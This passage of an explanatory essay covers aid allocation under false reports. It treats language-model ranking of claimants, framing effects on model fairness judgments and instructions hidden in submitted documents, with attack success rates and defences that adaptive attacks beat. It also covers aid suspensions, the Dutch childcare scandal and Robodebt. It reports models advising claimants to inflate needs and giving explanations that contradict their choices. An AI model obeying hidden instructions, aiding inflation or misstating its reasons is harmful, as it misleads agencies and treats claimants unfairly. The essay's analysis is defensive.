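These agents reported which places they preferred, not how much they needed them, so applying the results to aid takes some guesswork. If the results do apply, AI advice will make good rules work better and bad rules worse. People often exaggerate under the uniform rule even though it gains them nothing, and a model might advise them not to. Under a proportional rule, a model might advise every district to inflate its numbers, including districts whose officials would never have thought of it. The agents also named the rules and the best strategies without prompting, so an allocator should not expect a well-known loophole to go unnoticed.

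### Models that rank people by need

A city with more homeless households than places to house them could ask a language model which to help first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested this kind of ranking on records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought help in St. Louis, and of 500 emergency-room patients. A model compared cases two at a time, covering about 40 percent of all possible pairs, and a formula turned its choices into a ranking. Because the records were sensitive, the researchers used three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) that they could run themselves.

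The models sometimes preferred household A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such loops occurred in about 2 to 5 percent of groups of three households, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice. These rates correspond to consistency scores of 0.93 to 0.79, where 1 means no loops.

The researchers also ran the process twice. For the 698 families, Qwen's two rankings disagreed on 3.5 percent of pairs, or roughly 8,500, and Llama's disagreed on 6 percent. Some of this disagreement arose because each run compared a different sample of pairs. Although Qwen's rankings were more consistent between runs, it produced more loops than Llama, so an agency that measured only one kind of consistency would be misled about the other.

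These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that was always wrong in the same way would score perfectly. Newer and larger models may be more consistent. But even a small amount of randomness helps claimants who can apply repeatedly. A family near the cutoff with a 30 percent chance of passing each time would have a 66 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, if the results were independent. The allocator can prevent this by reusing its earlier judgment unless the facts have changed.

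The models sometimes also chose one household but gave an explanation that supported the other. Pokharel and colleagues used another model to work out which household the answer favoured. An agency that sent such an explanation to a rejected family might be giving a reason unrelated to the decision.

The prompt for homeless services told the models to rely only on the information provided, most of which was people's answers to a questionnaire. With only this information, a model can weigh the answers but can't tell whether they are true. Some of the questions are about events that leave records elsewhere, such as hospital stays and ambulance calls.

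### How the question changes the judgment

The standard of fairness a model applies can depend on what the allocator asks. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same problems 150 people had answered. In each, four individuals shared ten items, and the model played one of them. The researchers sometimes asked whether its share was acceptable, and sometimes whether it wanted to keep its share or swap with someone. They counted a decision not to swap as judging the share fair.

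| | Judged fair when asked if the share is acceptable | Judged fair when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

Most models, like the people, judged shares less fair when they could swap, but DeepSeek-R1 judged them fairer. Han and colleagues argue that the two questions differ in the decision they pose, not just in wording. The models whose reasoning they examined mostly compared the share with an equal or envy-free one when asked whether it was acceptable, but usually considered their own payoff when offered a swap. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees made little consistent difference, but replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered the rates, so wording also mattered somewhat.

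The study deliberately left out need, so it does not show how a model would judge a hungry family, but it is a good reason to test a question before relying on the answer. A model might apply different standards to the same file when asked "Does this household need help?" than when asked "Which of these two households needs help more?" An agency could run a few hundred old cases through both questions and have experienced staff review those where the answers conflict.

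The models were also more uniform than people, who disagreed a great deal about the same shares. If many agencies use one model, a phrase that sways the model in a claimant's favor at one agency will probably work at the others, and a broker could sell it to thousands of claimants.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A submitted document can also contain instructions for the model. A landlord's letter might include a line, in white text on a white page, telling any AI that reads it to rate the case as urgent. A clerk would not see the line, but the model receives the letter and the agency's instructions as one stream of text and may follow the hidden line. An intermediary who forwards claims could add such a line to every file, or add one that lowers the scores of families who refused to pay a bribe.

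People have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers of scientific papers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. One of the researchers defended the instructions as a way to catch reviewers who let AI do their work.

Security tests show that such instructions sometimes work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported attacking its own AI agent for web browsers with hidden instructions in 123 test cases. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. If each attempt had an independent 11.2 percent chance, at least one of ten applications would succeed about 70 percent of the time. Those tests involved web browsing and a model that is now more than a year old, so the rate for a current model reading aid claims could be very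 different.

Defences also tend to look stronger in their developers' tests than they are. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against hidden instructions and similar tricks, adapting the attack to each one. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. An allocator should therefore assume that some hidden instructions will get through, and limit their effects.

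### Separating the facts from the decision

An allocator can limit the damage by using separate systems to read the documents and make the decision. One model reads the file and fills in a fixed form, with entries such as a number for household size and a date for the loss of a job. A formula or a second model then decides from the form alone. An instruction in the documents to approve the claim has no effect, because the form has no field for approval. A moving letter also has no advantage over a clumsy one that contains the same facts.

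A hidden instruction can still make the first model enter nine people for a household of six, and so can an ordinary lie, which needs no technical skill. The allocator therefore also needs evidence for each important fact from a source the claimant does not control.

| Fact | What a claimant can produce with AI | Outside evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A complete application in a real person's name | A fingerprint or face check in person | A paid stand-in, if that person is not yet on the register |
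| Household size | A list of names and ages | Birth or school records, or a visit | A registry clerk, or neighbours who lend children |
| Loss of a job | A letter from the employer | Payroll or tax records | The employer |
| Flood damage | A description and photographs | Satellite images or a visit | A corrupt inspector |
| Illness | A doctor's letter | Confirmation from the clinic | Clinic staff |

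The allocator should look up the contact details itself, because a forged letter can include the forger's own phone number. It should also record the source of each fact, so that an auditor can see which decisions rested only on the claimant's word.

A fixed form will miss some kinds of need. A woman who writes that she cannot go home because her husband beats her may not fit any of the boxes, and there may be no outside record of the violence. The form can include a box that refers such letters to a trained person, although claimants will learn to write letters that get referred.

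Many of the poorest people have few records. A refugee who fled without papers may be unable to prove the size of her family or the loss of her farm, while an identity thief can use the victim's genuine records. School and tax records would have confirmed that the Wisconsin man existed, but only contacting him at an address the thief had not supplied would have revealed that he had never applied.

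## What should an allocator do when it suspects a false report?

Checking whether a report is false can take months, and families need food in the meantime. The allocator's actions during those months determine who is harmed if its suspicion is wrong. In 2023, USAID and WFP stopped food deliveries to all of Ethiopia, and millions of people who had stolen nothing lost their rations.

### Six ways to respond

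Suppose a district reports 60,000 hungry people, while the agency estimates 40,000 from satellite images and phone interviews. If the agency sends nothing until the district explains itself, and the report was true, 60,000 people go hungry because of a bad estimate. The agency could instead give the two figures equal weight and send 50,000 rations. If the report is true, the district is then 10,000 rations short, and if the estimate is true, it has 10,000 extra that could be stolen. Either error is half what it would be if the agency had relied only on the wrong figure. But a district that knows the formula can get 60,000 rations by reporting 80,000 hungry people.

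| Response | Who pays if the suspicion is wrong | Weakness if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supply | The people who needed the food | Whoever falsified the report may still eat well |
| Reduce the weight of the report | Residents, through smaller rations | The district can inflate its next report |
| Register everyone again | The agency, and anyone who misses the registration | It is slow, and the same officials may run it |
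| Deliver, then audit | The agency, which pays for the audit | The food has gone before anyone proves the theft |
| Switch from food to cash | Families in places where markets are empty or prices jump | Gatekeepers can demand a share of the cash |
| Bypass the intermediary | The agency, and the honest officials it replaces | The replacement costs more and may also steal |

Several of these measures are hard to carry out quickly. Uganda's recount of its refugees took eight months and cost about $8 for each person on the old register. WFP had planned to move from food to cash in Ethiopia well before the scandal, but cash rarely reached more than 20 percent of the people it was meant for, according to WFP's *Summary report on the evaluation of the country strategic plan for Ethiopia* (2025). Some families resisted the change because the cash was worth less than what they could get by selling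 the food. When WFP later replaced Ethiopian officials with non-governmental organisations, its costs rose.

### What a five-month stop costs

Suppose an area receives 100,000 rations a month and thieves divert 30 percent of them, so 70,000 reach the right people. The agency stops deliveries for five months and wins reforms that cut diversion to 10 percent. If the paused food helps nobody else, the right people lose 350,000 rations during the pause. After deliveries resume, they receive 20,000 more rations a month than before, so making up the loss takes 17.5 months.

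In general, if a pause of *m* months reduces the diverted share from *d*<sub>0</sub> to *d*<sub>1</sub>, the number of months needed to repay it is

*m*(1 − *d*<sub>0</sub>) / (*d*<sub>0</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>).

Whether the pause was worthwhile depends heavily on how much food was being stolen. If thieves were taking 80 percent and the reforms cut that to 10 percent, the extra food reaching recipients would make up for the food withheld during the pause in about six weeks. If they were taking 10 percent and the reforms cut it to 5 percent, this would take seven and a half years. Nobody knows where Ethiopia fell in this range, because WFP's full evaluation could not establish how much food had gone missing.

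The calculation also attributes the whole improvement to the stop. If the agency could have won the same reforms by negotiating for ten months while it kept delivering, the stop would leave the area permanently 250,000 rations worse off. The area gains from the stop only if negotiation would have taken more than 22.5 months. The reforms also have to last, because if officials find a way round them after a year, the area will have recovered only 240,000 of the 350,000 rations it lost.

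An agency that sends the paused food to another hungry region can avoid much of the total loss, but not the loss to the people it stopped feeding. The calculation also leaves out other harms of a pause. Stolen grain often ends up in local markets, where it keeps prices down, and rations that arrive in the twentieth month can't help a child who starved in the third.

### Ethiopia, 2023

The USAID Office of Inspector General dates the pause in Tigray to 3 May and the countrywide pause to 7 June. Associated Press' *U.S. will resume food aid to millions in Ethiopia after monthslong pause* (2023) puts the start in Tigray in mid-March. None of Tigray's 6 million people received food aid in May, according to a UN memo cited by Knickmeyer of the Associated Press. *USAID resumes food aid to refugees in Ethiopia after theft scandal* (Igoe, 2023) reported that refugees began to get food again in October.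 On 14 November USAID announced that it would resume food aid everywhere for a one-year trial, with deliveries starting in December. By then Tigray had gone without American food for about eight months.

The United States had first wanted the Ethiopian government to have no role in compiling lists or in moving, storing and handing out food. It got most of this. WFP and Catholic Relief Services took over the warehouses and distributions that the government had run. USAID's partners would track trucks by GPS and make spot checks on warehouses and mills, and the government promised to let outside monitors visit sites across the country. But government officials kept a say in who got food, because they and the aid organisations had to approve the beneficiary lists jointly. In 2026 there were still reports of officials and community leaders abusing the lists.

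The figures below on what happened to people during the pause come from the Associated Press's *Researchers have verified 1,329 hunger deaths in Ethiopia's Tigray region* (2023), Knickmeyer, the medical charity MSF (2023), the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission's *Resumption of timely adequate and responsive provision of food aid critical* and the humanitarian research group REACH (2024).

| Measure | What happened | What else could explain it |
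|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes in the surveyed parts of Tigray | 159 in March, 305 in July | The lean season, and families remembering recent deaths better |
| Children admitted for malnutrition at Tigray's main hospital | Up 28 percent from March to April | One month is a short period |
| Young children treated for severe malnutrition at Kule refugee camp | 44 a month in 2022, 86 a month in 2023 | Earlier cuts to rations |
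| Deaths of refugees in the Gambella region | At least 30 reported | Includes people attacked while looking for food outside the camps |
| South Sudanese crossing home from Ethiopia | 105,814 from August to December | Violence around the camps |

Some of the 1,329 hunger deaths in the Associated Press headline, which are often blamed on the pause, happened before it, because the researchers counted from the ceasefire of November 2022. But they covered only nine of Tigray's 88 subdistricts and 53 of its 643 camps for displaced people. The rise in monthly deaths, which nearly doubled in four months, is better evidence of the pause's effect. Local health authorities, who wanted the food back, helped produce the figures, and imperfect recall probably explains some of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

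WFP's own survey measure of how well people were eating is less clear. In Tigray it improved from 9.7 in 2022 to 44.6 in 2023, probably because the war had ended, although it might have risen much further with food aid. In Amhara, where new fighting broke out in 2023, it fell from 90.9 to 28.8. The evaluators concluded that the suspension notably harmed food security, reduced school enrolment and led more children to drop out. WFP does not make up missed distributions, so the families never received those rations.

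### Did only a stop produce reform?

When USAID announced the resumption, *Statement by Spokesperson Jessica Jennings* credited months of negotiation with "widespread and substantial reforms". The donors' case is that the negotiations produced these reforms because the food had stopped. Aid agencies had long put up with some corruption by Ethiopian officials, but within about five months of the countrywide stop, the government gave up the warehouses. Some American lawmakers from both parties approved of the suspension, and the senior Republican on the Senate's foreign relations committee said that aid should not resume without fundamental change. Donors can also argue that voters will not pay for food aid that feeds soldiers, so failing to respond firmly to a scandal could harm the hungry more in the long run than suspending aid.

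Inkstick's *Stopping Food Aid is Punishing Ethiopia's Most Vulnerable People*, a column by an advocate at a Washington peace group, argues that suspending aid punished hungry people for the behaviour of officials who did not go hungry. Its weakest evidence is from Yemen, where WFP and USAID suspended aid in 2019. It cites a UN estimate that 131,000 people died there of indirect causes such as lack of food, but that figure covers years of war and does not measure the effect of the suspension. The column's central point doesn't depend on Yemen. Suspending aid puts pressure on those who want it restored, and the officials accused of theft probably wanted that much less urgently than the families did.

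I think the donors are right that the stop pushed the Ethiopian government to act, but I still find a stop on this scale hard to justify. USAID's monitors found diversion in six of the country's 11 regions and one of its two self-governing cities, but the pause covered the whole country. It also covered refugees, whom WFP could identify with ration cards and, increasingly, with eye and fingerprint scans. The evaluation calls that system strong. Scans don't protect food in warehouses, so some reform was still needed there, but WFP could have tried to take control of the refugees' food first and keep it moving. The evaluators doubted that WFP had looked hard enough for ways to continue, though they acknowledged that it depended on a few large donors.

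### Somalia, 2023 and 2026

After the UN investigation of aid diversion in Somalia, the main donors responded differently than they had in Ethiopia. Two senior European Union officials told Reuters in September 2023 that the European Commission had temporarily suspended its funding for WFP in Somalia and would restore it once WFP met conditions such as vetting its local partners. A third official denied that any aid had stopped, as TimesLIVE's *EU temporarily holds back food aid in Somalia* reports. The Commission had given WFP's Somali operation just over $7 million the year before, less than 1 percent of the donations the operation received, so a suspension could not have hurt many people or put much pressure on anyone. The United States, by far the largest donor, chose not to pause food aid. An American official said only that the situations in Somalia and Ethiopia were different.

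Stopping deliveries would have made less sense in Somalia, because much of the theft there happened after families had received their money. WFP adopted a stronger plan against such theft in 2024, according to its evaluation of the Somalia programme. So an agency can change its controls without stopping deliveries for long, though nobody has published figures showing that diversion fell.

In January 2026 the United States suspended aid to Somalia for three weeks over the food in the demolished Mogadishu warehouse. WFP had the food back by the day the suspension began, so the suspension could have won only the Somali government's later expression of regret and, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. to Resume Food Aid After Somalia Acknowledges Disruptions to WFP Operations*, a larger warehouse in the port.

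### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

A government that suspects a household of a false report can take away all of its aid, as donors did to Ethiopia. The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, which covered part of the cost. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid the rest, the office reclaimed the entire allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and a parent has receipts for only €700 of the remaining €1,000. Reclaiming the allowance on the missing €300 would mean a bill of €270, but under the office's rule the parent owed €9,000.

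Officials chose whom to check partly with a model that gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application got no information about why the score was high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a use of the data that the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful in 2020. Officials also treated parents as suspects because of the childcare agency they used. The national ombudsman found in 2017 that the office had stopped payments to 232 families who used the same agency, before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong.

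It is unclear how many of the victims the model flagged, and parents would still have been subject to the all-or-nothing rule under a fairer model. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. About 69,500 parents applied for redress, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. By the end of 2025 the state had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 for each parent it recognised as a victim, according to answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 recognised parents.

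### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays unemployment benefits every fortnight and reduces them when a recipient earns money. From 2015 to 2019 the agency used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for recipients who had understated their earnings. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

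Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for 13 fortnights on benefits. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that much in each report. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the agency would claim she owed A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, and could add a 10 percent penalty. This mistake was most likely to affect students, casual workers and people between jobs.

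Before Robodebt, staff checked discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of them may have been overpaid, but averaging their income could not prove it. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

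### Safeguards, and how cheats could use them

The 232 Dutch families would have been much better off if the tax office had kept paying them while it investigated. Whether an allocator should keep paying depends on how often its flags are correct. Suppose it flags 1,000 households that each receive $100 a month, and each check takes three months. If 29 percent of the flags are correct, as with the detector that searched records of which one in a hundred was false, stopping payment withholds $213,000 from honest families, while continuing gives $87,000 to cheats. If 68 percent are correct, stopping withholds $96,000 from honest families, while continuing gives $204,000 to cheats.

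Withholding a dollar from a hungry family does more harm than paying a dollar to someone who lied about their need. If the allocator considers withholding *k* times as harmful, it should keep paying as long as the share of flags that are correct is below *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 5, it should pay unless more than 83 percent of flags are correct. Repaying honest families in full afterwards lowers *k*, but not to 1, because a family may have sold its goat while it waited for the money.

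Cheats can exploit this rule by dragging out the check, so the allocator should give the check a deadline and ask recipients to collect the continued payments in person. The allocator can also hold the first payment to a new online account for a few days while it contacts the person at an address from another source. A thief who enrols a ghost student may need only one payment, and nobody yet depends on that money.

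An allocator that loses an appeal over its method should suspend that method for everyone until a court or an independent reviewer has settled the question. From 2017, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The welfare agency neither challenged these rulings nor stopped averaging, and the rulings were not public, so each one helped only the person who had appealed. A fraud ring could file thousands of appeals to delay recovery, but the allocator can hear them together if the claims share a bank account or phone number.

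A human reviewer has to see the reasons for a flag and be free to reject it. The Dutch officials saw only a score, which makes it easy to assume that something is wrong. Reviewers can also take bribes. Assigning cases at random and reviewing some of them a second time would limit this. Claimants who learn the reasons for a flag will know what to change next time, so the allocator can show them the disputed fact without its weight, as with poverty scores.

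The allocator should reclaim only the money it can show it overpaid. This avoids the worst part of the Dutch rule, but people who lied also need to face a penalty, and the allocator should have to prove that they lied. Some claimants will destroy their payslips to make lying harder to prove, so the allocator should get earnings records from employers, as Australian staff used to.

Compensation for false accusations can attract false claims. Every Dutch parent recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and about 60 percent received exactly that, so the others averaged about €56,000. The flat sum spared parents from having to prove their losses to the office that had harmed them, but it could exceed what they had lost. A 2026 government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen responds to press reports of possible overcompensation. Roughly 27,000 applicants were not recognised. They did not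 necessarily lie, since many may have had a real dispute with the tax office that fell outside the scheme. The tax office could check claims against its own records of stopped payments and reclaimed money, which applicants cannot alter.
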